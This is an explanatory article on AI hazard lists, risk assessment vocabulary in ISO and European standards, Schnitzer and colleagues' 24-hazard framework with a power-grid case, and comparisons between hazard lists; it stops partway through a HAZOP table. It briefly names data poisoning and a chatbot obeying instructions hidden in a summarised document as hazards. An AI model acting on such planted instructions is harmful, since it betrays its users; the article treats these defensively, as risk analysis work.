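# AI hazard lists, risk assessment standards and assurance cases for high-risk AI

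## What do hazard, risk and trustworthiness mean for an AI system?

An AI hazard list sets out the ways an artificial intelligence (AI) system can cause harm, from biased training data to a user who trusts the output too much. Engineers work through the list while they build a system. Standards bodies, which publish agreed technical rules, include hazard lists in their documents on risk assessment, and regulators ask developers to show that they have found the hazards and dealt with them. Developers can show this with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. The subject carries most legal weight in the European Union, where the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Apart from bans, the Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices.

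The people who write AI hazard lists come from machine safety, car electronics, corporate risk management and machine learning, and they use "hazard" and "risk" as their own fields do. Two teams can therefore assess the same system using the same words and still disagree about which fault to fix first.

### From hazard to harm

Much of the safety vocabulary goes back to ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51. Two global organisations, each made up of national members, wrote it together: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They meant it for the committees that draft standards, whatever the product. Its core terms are these:

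- Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.
- A hazard is a potential source of harm.
- A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to one or more hazards.
- A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm.
- Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

Suppose a car brakes automatically when a neural network detects a person in the camera image. The developers trained the network on pictures that contained few dark-skinned pedestrians. This defect is realistic. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier et al., 2023) cites evidence that standard detection models find light-skinned pedestrians significantly better than dark-skinned ones. One evening a dark-skinned pedestrian steps into the road. The network does not detect the pedestrian, so the car does not brake, and the pedestrian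 suffers a broken leg.

The broken leg is the harm. The hazard, as traditionally understood, is the moving car. The hazardous situation is a person standing in its path, and the hazardous event is the missed braking. Guide 51 has no special term for the training pictures that start this chain. They are a cause of the event, but the guide's definition of a hazard, "potential source of harm", is broad enough to include them too, which accounts for much of the later confusion.

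ISO/IEC Guide 51 describes risk as a "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. In an invented example, a car meets a pedestrian of the under-represented kind in its path 100 times a year, the network misses one in 1,000 of them, and in half of those cases neither the driver nor the pedestrian prevents the collision. The expected number of collisions is 100 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. A fleet of 10,000 cars with this network would have about 500 such collisions a year. The guide prescribes no formula for combining probability and severity, so assessors have to decide for themselves how to weigh a rare death against frequent bruises.

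In the same vocabulary, safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Some risk, called residual risk, always remains after control measures. ISO/IEC advise against the adjective "safe" where it adds nothing, and prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". They write that the public takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when it means protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm. Hazard lists matter mainly because nobody estimates the risk of an unrecognised hazard or designs anything against it.

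Guide 51 also leaves open who should recognise the hazards. A committee can assess specific, known hazards and write the results into a standard for one product, or it can leave the assessment to the manufacturer, who must then identify the product's hazards. General AI standards will almost always have to leave it to the manufacturer, because they cover products as different as cars and chatbots.

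### How "hazard" shifts its meaning

In machinery, a hazard is usually something one can point at, such as a moving blade. In the international electrotechnical vocabulary, the term can be qualified by the hazard's origin or the expected harm, as in crushing, cutting, electric shock and drowning hazards (Electropedia, *hazard*, 2013).

A narrower idea of hazard was needed for car electronics, because the danger there lies in what a control system does to the vehicle. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) is the vocabulary of the ISO 26262 series on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system doing its job correctly. It covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. A malfunction results from a fault, an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, such as a broken circuit or a programming error. The pedestrian example fits this badly, because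 the camera and processor work and the network computes exactly what its training produced.

A companion standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It takes the ISO 26262 definition of hazard and replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", so the definition now covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken. The causes it lists include a system's inability to perceive its surroundings correctly, and it notes that they are particularly relevant to machine learning. It describes more steps leading to harm than Guide 51 does. A "performance insufficiency", here the network's weak detection of some pedestrians, has no effect until a "triggering condition" activates it, here the arrival of such a pedestrian. The network's output is then wrong, the vehicle behaves hazardously, and harm results if someone is in the way and nobody regains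 control in time. ISO 21448 acknowledges that these insufficiencies could be called systematic faults, but it treats them separately because the remedies differ.

Schnitzer and colleagues, who work at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, go even further back and define AI hazards as the underlying causes of a system's inability to uphold its intended functionality. In the car, one such hazard could be biased training data, introduced when developers collect or prepare the data. Another could be a poor choice of loss function, the formula whose value training tries to minimise. If the formula measures only average accuracy, the network can do well on it while missing a minority of pedestrians. Schnitzer and colleagues start this early because an AI system derives its behaviour from large amounts of data, which makes it hard to evaluate directly in operation, whereas certain problems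 recur across the life cycle of AI systems and developers can look for them there. They compiled a general list of AI hazards, an idea they took from machinery, where an annex to EU legislation lists hazards for the whole sector.

The vocabularies divide the same accident differently:

| Step in the accident | ISO/IEC Guide 51 | ISO 21448 | Schnitzer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few dark-skinned pedestrians in the training pictures | No separate term | Possible origin of a performance insufficiency | AI hazard |
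| Network misses the pedestrian | No separate term | Insufficient output | Loss of intended functionality |
| Car does not brake | Hazardous event | Hazardous behaviour | Effect of the AI hazard |
| Pedestrian in the car's path | Hazardous situation | Part of the scenario | No separate term |
| Broken leg | Harm | Harm | Harm |

Medical device makers had a similar argument that did not involve AI. One example of a hazard in ISO 14971, their risk management standard, is incorrect information, for instance on a display. *Hazard and hazardous situation*, a guide to the standard from the consultancy Johner Institute, objects that incorrect information cannot injure anyone directly and is only a link in a chain of causes that can end in a hazard. Many companies therefore use a stricter definition of hazard.

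The objection applies fully to biased data. Nobody can give biased data a severity, because severity describes the injury that may result, and the same skewed set of pictures matters a great deal in a car and very little in a program that sorts holiday photographs. The advantage of the root-cause sense is that one list can serve many projects, since biased data can occur in almost any machine learning project, and a developer can act on an entry before a vehicle exists. Both senses are useful as long as they have different names: "hazard" for the potential source of harm, and "AI hazard" for the root cause in the system or in the way people build or use it. Some standards call the root cause a "risk source".

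### Two definitions of risk

Definitions of "risk" are split in a similar way, with larger consequences. ISO's *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be negative, positive or both, so an unexpected gain also counts. The objectives are those of an organisation, since the document gives guidelines on managing the risk organisations face. A third edition is in preparation, and the comment period on the committee draft closed on 1 March 2026.

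Suppose a tool that ranks job applications for a large employer has two faults. It learned from past hiring decisions, most of which favoured men, and it gives women lower scores than equally qualified men. It also freezes on busy days, and the recruiters lose two days of work.

If the employer's objective is to fill posts quickly with competent people, the freezing may well be the greater risk under ISO 31000. It delays every busy recruitment round, while the bias hardly affects the objective, because enough competent men remain on the shortlist and rejected women never see their scores. If risk instead means the probability and severity of harm to people, the bias is the greater risk. It affects every woman who applies and keeps some of them from getting a job, while the freezing only makes applicants wait a short time.

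ISO 31000 allows objectives of any kind, so an employer that counts equal treatment or compliance with the law among its objectives would put the bias first. But the applicants' protection then depends on which objectives the employer has chosen.

The other qualification concerns Guide 51, whose definition of harm covers only health, property and the environment. A job lost through discrimination falls outside it unless the loss makes someone ill, so on a strict reading the biased tool carries almost no risk. The AI Act keeps the guide's formula but counts harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European standard prEN 18228, released for comment in May 2026, does the same. It is narrower than Guide 51 in one respect, because it counts damage to property or the environment only when that damage can affect people's health,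 safety or fundamental rights. Its scope also excludes the ISO 31000 perspective by stating that the document is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

EU officials had made this point well before the draft appeared. In the European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), a set of webinar slides, Tatjana Evas matched the Act's definition of risk to Guide 51 and contrasted it with the "effect of uncertainty" wording. Josep Soler Garrido, of the Commission's Joint Research Centre, listed the definition of risk among the main points where two international standards, ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management and ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, do not fit the Act. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* calls the differences between managing risks to an organisation's objectives and addressing risks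 to individuals "fundamental". The hiring tool suggests that this is fair, because a company could follow an ISO 31000 process correctly and still leave the bias near the bottom of its register.

### Trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is the ability of a system to meet its stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Under ISO 31000, stakeholders include anyone whom a decision can affect, so the rejected applicant and the pedestrian are stakeholders as well as the customer who paid for the system.

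Lists of the components of trustworthiness vary, but the same ones recur. For high-risk systems, the Joint Research Centre describes accuracy, robustness (resilience to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system's surroundings), cybersecurity, transparency, human oversight, record keeping and data quality. Schnitzer and colleagues include safety, privacy and the fundamental rights of affected people among the requirements, and fairness appears in their example of a tool that screens CVs. Safety is only one component, so a hiring tool that injures nobody can still be unfair, and a braking system can have an excellent safety record even if its makers cannot explain any of its decisions.

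The components also conflict with one another. A detailed log of every score the hiring tool gives helps an auditor find the bias, but it also stores more personal data about the applicants. The Joint Research Centre therefore expects European standards to set out the trade-offs between requirements, which a checklist of separate requirements would miss.

An AI hazard is, in effect, a way of losing one of these components. Biased data threatens fairness, and in the car it threatens safety too. The hardest part of the definition to meet is "verifiable". *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), published by the IET, a British engineering institution, explains that traditional safety arguments rely on proof that a system behaves deterministically and that this behaviour is safe across all its functions. But a learning algorithm inherits the imperfections of its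 input data, and its decisions may be hard to explain. The IET concludes that developers will need other kinds of safety argument to close the gap between AI and conventional good practice.

### The documents and the people who write them

People call almost any of these publications a "standard", and Guide 51 itself uses the word for international standards, technical specifications, technical reports and guides. The differences between these document types matter to anyone who reads that a product "follows an ISO standard".

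A technical report provides information and sets no requirements. For example, CEN-CENELEC's draft *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* explains how the European AI standards relate to one another and contains no requirements or guidance. A technical specification can set requirements, but committees use it where the technology is still changing or where they cannot yet agree on a full standard. Some full international standards, such as ISO 31000, only give guidance.

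A management system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, sets requirements for an organisation's policies, responsibilities and internal checks. An auditor who finds that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001 learns how the company runs its processes, but not whether a particular hiring tool treats women fairly. A product standard covers what the company sells. The European Commission slides also criticise the two international AI standards for focusing on organisations and paying limited attention to products.

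Three bodies matter most for AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee that writes international AI standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a voluntary guide called the AI Risk Management Framework. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, writes standards for the AI Act at the European Commission's request. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, those standards are meant to turn the Act's broad requirements into practical steps, for instance by setting out which statistical properties of a dataset are worth measuring.

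JTC 21 drafts many of its own texts but can also adopt suitable ones from SC 42, which, according to The European Files, keeps the gap between European and international rules as small as possible. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the agreements behind this let European standards refer to international ones or adopt them in full. An adopted text may then become a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that supports an EU law. Companies that meet a harmonised standard gain a legal benefit that they don't get from meeting an SC 42 or NIST document alone.

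## What does an AI hazard list contain, and how is it used in a project?

In 2023, Schnitzer and colleagues published a list of 24 AI hazards and a procedure for working through it during system development, called the AI Hazard Management framework. They considered the general guidance from ISO and NIST too abstract to apply easily.

### A model from machine safety

Safety engineers often begin with a preliminary hazard list, an inventory of the significant hazards a design could introduce, and then examine each entry in a preliminary hazard analysis. *MIL-STD-882C*, an older US military standard on system safety, lists the two as consecutive tasks. Engineers can draw up the list from experience with similar products, before there is much of a design to analyse. Failure mode and effects analysis, another common method, depends more on the design because engineers work out how each part could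 fail. The method is awkward to apply to a neural network, whose output can be wrong even when no part has failed.

Schnitzer and colleagues modelled their AI hazard list on the machinery list in Annex I of the EU's machinery directive, *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006). The annex covers moving parts, electricity, extreme temperatures, fire, explosion, noise, vibration, radiation and the danger of being trapped inside a machine.

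Manufacturers must first determine the limits of the machine, including misuse they can reasonably foresee. They then identify its hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, and reduce them in a fixed order: they design out hazards as far as possible, add protective measures such as guards against the remaining risks, and warn users about any risks that are still left. A requirement applies only if the machine has the corresponding hazard. The maker of a machine without a laser can skip the requirements on laser radiation, but still has to read the whole annex to find out which parts apply. The AI framework uses the same kind of filter.

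The AI list differs in two ways from the annex it is modelled on. First, the annex attaches a binding requirement to each hazard. For example, a manufacturer who cannot prevent contact with a moving part has to fit a guard or another protective device. The AI list only names and describes the hazards, though Schnitzer and colleagues intended to add methods for managing each of them later. Second, most entries in the annex are things that can injure someone directly, while the AI list consists of root causes. The annex does contain a few root causes, and an AI hazard list in effect expands on two of them at length: faults in control software and errors in control logic. The annex requires that neither lead to a hazardous situation.

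A new Machinery Regulation will replace the directive in a few weeks, on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body. The European Commission must then add requirements for high-risk AI to the new regulation's annex by 2 August 2028, according to the Northern Irish Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026).

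### The 24 AI hazards

Schnitzer and colleagues collected the hazards from literature on safety, ethics and security in several sectors. They selected hazards to suit one industrial project, the power-grid detector described below, and say the list mainly covers deep neural networks (those with many layers). They divide an AI system's life into five stages: scoping; data collection and preparation; modelling; evaluation and deployment; and monitoring and maintenance. Some hazards belong to several stages, and this section introduces each at its earliest stage.

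Seven hazards can arise during scoping, when the team decides what to build:

- An inadequate specification of the operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is designed to operate. If nobody has written down whether the automatically braking car must cope with fog, nobody will test it in fog.
- An inappropriate degree of automation. Unexpected behaviour is more dangerous when no person stands between the output and the action.
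- Inadequate planning of performance requirements, for instance a metric that does not represent what the system is for.
- Insufficient development documentation, which leaves an auditor unable to reconstruct decisions.
- An inappropriate degree of transparency to end users, who may then misuse the system.
- Missing requirements for the hardware. A network that is accurate in the laboratory may run too slowly on the computer in the car.
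- Poor model design choices, a hazard that continues into the modelling stage.

The data stage adds nine more, the largest group:

- An untrustworthy data source, a particular concern when the data comes from a third party.
- A lack of data understanding. The developer of a hiring tool might not know that a zero under "years of experience" means that the applicant left the field empty.
- Discriminatory data bias, where shortcomings in the data systematically disadvantage a group of people.
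- Harm to people's privacy through the use of personal data.
- Incorrect labels. A label is the right answer attached to a training example, such as "pedestrian", and a model that trains on wrong answers learns them.
- Data poisoning, an attack in which someone slips malicious examples into the training data so that the model learns behaviour its developers did not intend.
- Insufficient data representation. The training data should have the same distribution as the data in operation, with enough examples of rare cases.
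- Problems with synthetic data. Simulated pictures can look right to people and still differ from real ones in ways that affect the model.
- Inappropriate data splitting. Developers normally divide their data into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set for the final evaluation. A developer who also trains on the test set gets a flattering result, much as a pupil does who has seen the exam.

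Five hazards first arise in modelling. The first covers both overfitting, where a model adapts too closely to its training data, including random quirks, and does badly on new data, and underfitting, where it adapts too little and misses the pattern. Lack of explainability can keep developers from noticing defects in the data or the model. Unreliability in corner cases concerns rare or ambiguous inputs, such as a pedestrian carrying a large mirror. Lack of robustness means that small changes to an ordinary input produce large changes in the output. The fifth, "uncertainty concerns", covers systems that report a misleading level of confidence with their output, or none.

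The evaluation and deployment stage has one new hazard, operational data issues. A test set only approximates the data the system will receive, and the real data may differ from it in unexpected ways.

The last two entries, data drift and concept drift, emerge over time. Data drift is a change in the inputs. For example, if the employer with the hiring tool opens an office abroad, it starts to receive CVs in unfamiliar formats. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between an input and the correct output. The CVs may look the same as before, but the job has changed, so applicants who would have done well three years ago no longer would. Developers can detect data drift by comparing new inputs with old ones, but to detect concept drift they generally need new correct answers, which here means information on how recent recruits have performed.

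### When, how and by whom

Every entry has a tag with three parts, which Schnitzer and colleagues call axes. One axis is the life-cycle stage, which shows the developer when to look for the hazard. Early attention is worthwhile because defects carry over into later stages. For example, biased data that nobody corrects in the data stage produces a biased model, and correcting a model usually takes more work than correcting the data.

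The "mode" of a hazard indicates how to deal with it. Technical hazards have metrics and remedies that a computer can often apply automatically. Socio-technical hazards also have metrics, but people must first make a social or cultural judgement, such as which differences between men's and women's scores are unfair. Procedural hazards come from what developers do. They are hard to quantify, so the remedy is qualitative, such as a written justification for choosing one type of model over another.

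A hazard's "level" indicates who should address it. The AI system is the software, and its developer is mainly responsible for hazards at that level. The AI application also includes the hardware and the surroundings, which in the car example are the vehicle and the roads. Addressing hazards at the application level requires a wider group that includes domain experts.

| Mode | AI system level | AI application level |
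|---|---|---|
| Technical | Incorrect labels; data poisoning; insufficient representation; synthetic data; over- and underfitting; corner cases; robustness; uncertainty; data drift; concept drift | Operational data issues |
| Socio-technical | Discriminatory bias; privacy; explainability | None |
| Procedural | Performance planning; documentation; data source; data understanding; data splitting; model design | Operational design domain; degree of automation; transparency to users; hardware |

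Eleven of the 24 hazards are technical and ten are procedural. Protection against the procedural hazards consists of one person checking another's written reasons.

Some of the tags are debatable. Discriminatory bias is tagged only with the data stage and the system level, which makes it the responsibility of the AI developer. But in the pedestrian example, the same unfairness could also come from the loss function. That would count on the list as a poor design choice or bad performance planning, so a team that ticks off bias once the data is clean could miss it. The list also has no socio-technical hazards at the application level, although the unfairness of a hiring tool depends partly on how recruiters use its scores.

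### From the list to a test result

The framework follows the steps of ISO 31000 so that companies can fit it into their existing risk procedures. It merges risk estimation and risk evaluation into a single assessment step because the two overlap heavily in AI development. The team carries out the resulting three steps, identification, assessment and treatment, at every stage of the life cycle. The framework takes its concept of risk from Guide 51, however, so it does not share ISO 31000's focus on an organisation's objectives.

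The team identifies the relevant hazards by first setting aside those on the full list that do not belong to the current stage. Nine of the 24 remain for the modelling stage. Domain experts and data scientists then remove hazards that do not matter for the application, such as incorrect labels when the system learns by trial and error without labels. The team must give written reasons for every decision to keep or drop a hazard. The reasons for dropping one matter most, because nobody will test for it afterwards and a mistake may be discovered only through an accident.

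To assess the remaining hazards, the team chooses a metric and an acceptance criterion for each. For overfitting, the metric could be the gap between the model's performance on training data and on validation data, and the criterion could be the largest gap the team will tolerate. For a procedural hazard, the developer documents the decisions and a second person judges whether they make sense. The criteria depend on how much harm an error can do. A diagnostic tool that overlooks a disease can do more damage than a hiring tool that overlooks a good applicant, so it needs a stricter limit on missed cases.

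Schnitzer and colleagues want domain experts, data scientists and business representatives to set these limits together. This group leaves out the people who would suffer from the errors, which is a weakness in cases like the hiring tool, where a biased score does little harm to the employer. The limits also apply to test results, not to risk as Guide 51 defines it. The framework has no step for converting a five-point fall in accuracy into a probability of injury, so the experts have to make that conversion themselves when they set the limit.

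If a result misses its limit, the team treats the hazard and measures again. For example, if small disturbances in the input cause a model to make errors, the developers can retrain it on augmented data, which includes altered versions of the training examples. If such data is too complex or expensive to produce, they can use regularisation, which typically adds a penalty to the loss function to discourage the model from fitting its training data too closely. The machinery directive ranks design changes above guards and guards above warnings. The AI framework has no such ranking, so the team chooses the most suitable measure.

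Treating one hazard can make another worse. For example, regularisation may make a model more robust but lower its overall performance, so that it fails a criterion it used to meet. The team therefore has to consider such trade-offs before choosing a measure and recheck the affected criteria afterwards.

The team repeats the cycle until the system meets all criteria or the team concludes that it cannot. If it cannot, the developer must be warned and additional safeguards must be added, but the framework has no rule for abandoning the project. Similarly, under the machinery directive, if the state of the art does not allow a machine to meet a requirement fully, the manufacturer must come as close as possible. Whether or not the system meets the criteria, the team keeps a structured record for an auditor of what it did and why.

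### A calculation with invented numbers

This example, with invented numbers, uses the robustness hazard to show how metrics and criteria interact. A model sorts electrical recordings into "fault" and "no fault". The test set holds 1,000 recordings of each kind, and the developers make a second version of it with added measurement noise. The team has decided in advance that accuracy must be at least 95% on the clean recordings and may fall by no more than 3 percentage points on the noisy ones.

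| Model (invented figures) | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Fall in points | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.0% | 90.0% | 7.0 | Fails: falls too far |
| Retrained on augmented data | 95.5% | 93.5% | 2.0 | Meets both criteria |
| Strongly regularised | 90.5% | 89.5% | 1.0 | Fails: clean accuracy too low |

Retraining makes the model more robust to noise but less accurate on clean recordings. Errors fall from 200 to 130 on the 2,000 noisy recordings and rise from 60 to 90 on the 2,000 clean ones.

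Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how common noise is in operation. Let *p* be the share of recordings that are as noisy as those in the test. The original model then has an error rate of 3(1 − *p*) + 10*p* = 3 + 7*p* per cent, and the retrained model has an error rate of 4.5(1 − *p*) + 6.5*p* = 4.5 + 2*p* per cent. These rates are equal at *p* = 0.3, so if fewer than 30% of real recordings are noisy, the retrained model makes more mistakes than the original, even though only the retrained model passed the test. The team needs to know the conditions of use to estimate *p*, so a poor specification of the operational design domain also undermines the robustness test.

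The strongly regularised model has the smallest fall in accuracy but is worse than the original on both sets. It would have passed if the only limit were on the fall. Accuracy also counts missed faults and false alarms equally. The original model's 60 errors on clean recordings could be 30 missed faults and 30 false alarms. If all 30 additional errors after retraining are missed faults, the number of missed faults doubles and the model still passes. A separate limit on missed faults would prevent this.

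### The power-grid case

Schnitzer and colleagues tried out their procedure on a detector for high-impedance ground faults. In such a fault, current leaks from a power line into the ground through a poor conductor, such as dry soil or a tree. The current is small and the fault is hard to recognise, even for specialists, but it can start a wildfire. The detector is a deep neural network that analyses voltage and current over time to detect these faults. At the time of the study, it only raised an alarm, and a person decided what to do.

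The researchers simulated the framework's use by interviewing the project's lead data scientist and domain expert in three sessions totalling four hours. The developers did not use it while they built the detector. The published account follows four hazards.

The team ruled out discriminatory data bias during hazard identification. It recorded that the training data consisted only of voltage and current measurements, so it saw no way for the data to discriminate against groups of people. This is convincing for bias as the list defines it. However, a detector trained on data from only a few regions could miss more faults elsewhere, which would affect the people living there. That problem belongs under insufficient data representation, which is not among the four hazards in the account.

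Lack of robustness was only partly relevant. The team considered deliberate attacks extremely unlikely because creating manipulated data and getting it into the system would take so much effort, so it concentrated on noisy measurements. Data scientists and domain experts would produce an augmented data set, mostly by simulation, and set a maximum tolerable fall in performance. If performance fell further than that, they would retrain the model on augmented data and then check both robustness and overall performance. Excluding attacks is the most questionable decision in the case, since power grids are obvious targets and the effort an attack requires can change. However, the team recorded its reason, so an auditor can challenge it.

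Transparency to end users mattered because it is hard to follow how the network reaches its output, and a decision based on that output might shut down the grid. The team had no numerical measure of transparency, so it considered what the users, who are experts in the field, would need to know. Its remedy was a dashboard that shows each detected fault and the input data behind it. It is uncertain how much this helps, because specialists find these faults difficult to spot in the same kind of measurements. Informing the user would also come last in the machinery directive's order of measures.

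Data drift was a concern because grids differ in size and climate, and temperature and humidity affect the measurements. A detector that works in one place may do worse in another, and climate change may affect it in the long run. The project planned to retrain the model with local data before using it in a new grid. It also planned to compare operational data with the training data at regular intervals and take countermeasures, such as retraining, if they differed significantly. Much of this has to happen before deployment, but the list assigns data drift only to monitoring and maintenance, so a team that filtered the list strictly by stage would address it late.

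The case provides much weaker evidence of the framework's effectiveness than Schnitzer and colleagues claim. They report no thresholds, test results, or failure rates with and without the framework. The robustness problem is hypothetical, since they assume that the model fails its test in order to describe the treatment. The case also cannot show whether the list is complete, because they compiled it around this project's requirements.

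The interviews make it plausible that a knowledgeable team can go through the decisions in a reasonable time and leave a record that others can check. However, the four hours cover only the conversation, not the work of simulating data, retraining models or building a dashboard. A proper trial could have several teams build the same detector, half of them using the framework, and compare missed faults, false alarms and hours worked.

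### Later versions

The follow-up paper, *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024), is more specific about tests. It applies the list to a driverless regional train, where a neural network has to find the track in camera images. It calls the hazards "AI safety concerns" and breaks each one down into goals, and the goals into requirements that a checker can mark as met or not met. The results are meant as evidence in an assurance case.

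Incorrect labels are one example of an AI hazard. One annotator may mark only the metal rails in an image and another the entire track, so the annotators have to pass a test on the labelling guidelines. A person also has to review a set percentage of the labels, and software searches for suspicious ones. To find out how much incorrect labels affect performance, the developers train the same network twice, once with accurate labels and once with deliberately corrupted ones, and compare the two on accurately labelled test images. The difference must stay below a threshold.

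The train study supplies some of the methods that were missing from the list in 2023, but it works through only three hazards. It leaves the percentage and the threshold as symbols for a team of AI, safety and domain experts to replace with numbers. How to determine such thresholds needs further research. Schnitzer and colleagues also acknowledge that dealing with every listed concern does not provide an estimate of how likely the train is to cause harm.

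The 2023 list fits generative AI, which produces text, images or code, less well. It has no separate entry for a chatbot that invents facts, or for one that follows instructions hidden in a document it is summarising. Sonja Zillner, who worked on both studies, has since led development of a separate risk management process for generative AI in Siemens's industrial products. ESWC's *Keynotes Announcement*, for a 2025 conference on web technology, describes the process as "currently being rolled out at Siemens". Zillner's abstract in CoopIS's *Keynote Lectures* names cybersecurity, reliability, robustness, safety, transparency and human oversight as concerns, but gives no hazard list or results.

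Zillner, Schnitzer and a third author published a paper on that process in 2026. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues cite that paper in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) as evidence that industry has adopted such lists, though the evidence comes from the company that developed the process. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues derive 40 risk sources from the AI Act and leave the comparison with the 24 hazards to future work.

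## Do different hazard lists agree, and can any list be complete?

Apart from the list of 24 AI hazards, one list has eight entries and another has 1,725. Schnitzer and colleagues noted in 2026 that lists of AI risks vary in scope, focus and level of detail. Their compilers wrote for different users and divided the same problems into very different numbers of entries, so it is hard to measure how far the lists agree. It is even harder to tell whether a list is complete, because nobody has a full inventory of the ways AI can cause harm to check it against.

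### One fault in five lists

*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) describes nine "safety concerns" about neural networks that interpret camera images for cars. It was written at Bosch, a car parts supplier, for engineers who have to argue that such a network is safe. Many of the concerns, such as poor labels and misleading confidence, closely resemble some of the 24 hazards. The ninth is about metrics. For a car travelling at 30 km/h, the usual metrics count missing a pedestrian 500 metres away as heavily as missing one directly in front of the car.

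*Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) has only eight top-level entries, but each is much broader. Steimers and Schneider work at the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety and wanted a basis for assessing AI in protective devices and assistance systems. Three of the sources are ethical: fairness, privacy, and the degree of automation and control. The other five affect reliability: the complexity of the task and its surroundings, transparency and explainability, security, hardware, and the maturity of the technology.

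*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's list, which is mainly for companies considering whether to use generative AI. The list sorts risks by whether they originate in the input (including the training data), during inference (when the model processes a request), in the output, or outside the technology. Its entries include copyright infringement, job losses and student plagiarism, which an engineer working on a braking system can ignore. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), the Atlas now also has a category for agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence.

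The largest of the five, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), is a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that compiles existing classifications of AI risk. The version that the journal *Patterns* published in 2026 holds 1,725 entries from 74 documents, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The entries range from broad headings such as "privacy risks" to specific ways of leaking personal data. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) is narrower, with 947 entries about computer vision alone.

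The fault from the pedestrian example, training pictures with few dark-skinned pedestrians, ends up in a different place in each list:

| List | Entries | How the compilers arrived at them | Where the fault belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willers and colleagues | 9 | Engineering analysis of neural networks in cars | Data that does not approximate the real world |
| Steimers and Schneider | 8 | Research literature, regulation and accidents | Fairness; complexity of the task and its surroundings |
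| Bagehorn and colleagues | Dozens | Earlier research, real cases and experts | Data bias; unrepresentative risk testing |
| Slattery and colleagues | 1,725 | Systematic search for existing lists | Unequal performance across groups |
| Zendel and colleagues | 947 | Guide words applied to each part of a vision system | No direct entry; the closest concern how objects reflect light |

Four of the five lists have an obvious place for the fault, so they agree on its importance, but they would lead the developer to do different work. The Bosch entry calls for comparing the collected pictures with the conditions on the road. IBM's entry on unrepresentative testing adds a check of the test set, because a test set with the same gap would hide the fault. The MIT entry describes an outcome, so the natural response is to compare detection rates between groups of people. A team that used only one of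 the lists could easily do only one of these jobs.

Names don't reliably show whether two entries match. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can mean that a model does not leak its training data or that a government does not spy on its citizens. The Atlas links its entries to related ones in other lists, and its entry for hallucination, where a model produces false content, has two such links. One is to "confabulation" in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is the same fault under another name. The other is to "overreliance" in a list by the software security organisation OWASP. Overreliance is a mistake by the user, and the Atlas has a separate entry for it.

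### How guide words generate hazards

Most compilers of hazard lists collect hazards that someone has already described. Zendel and colleagues generated theirs with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method that engineers developed for chemical plants in the early 1970s. A team takes an item in the plant, one of its parameters and a guide word, and asks what the combination could mean. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve, its flow and the words "too much". According to the same paper, the HAZOP standard has no guide words for the tasks of an automated vehicle, so anyone who applies the method to AI has to adapt it.

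Zendel and colleagues first drew a general model of how information passes through a vision system, from the scene to the result. Light leaves its sources, passes through a medium such as air or fog, and bounces off objects. It then reaches the camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. They divided the model into seven parts: light sources, medium, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Each part has parameters. The medium, for instance, has transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles.

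They used 17 guide words. Seven are standard, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", and the other ten concern space and time, such as "close" or "faster". With 52 parameters in total, this gave 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. For each one, contributors wrote down at least one meaning if they could find any, then its consequences, and then any resulting hazard:

| Part and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
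|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Overexposure of lit objects |
| Object, texture | No | The surface is completely uniform | No reliable match between two cameras' images |
| Objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern | Confusion of one object with another |
| Electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | Loss of detail in dark areas |

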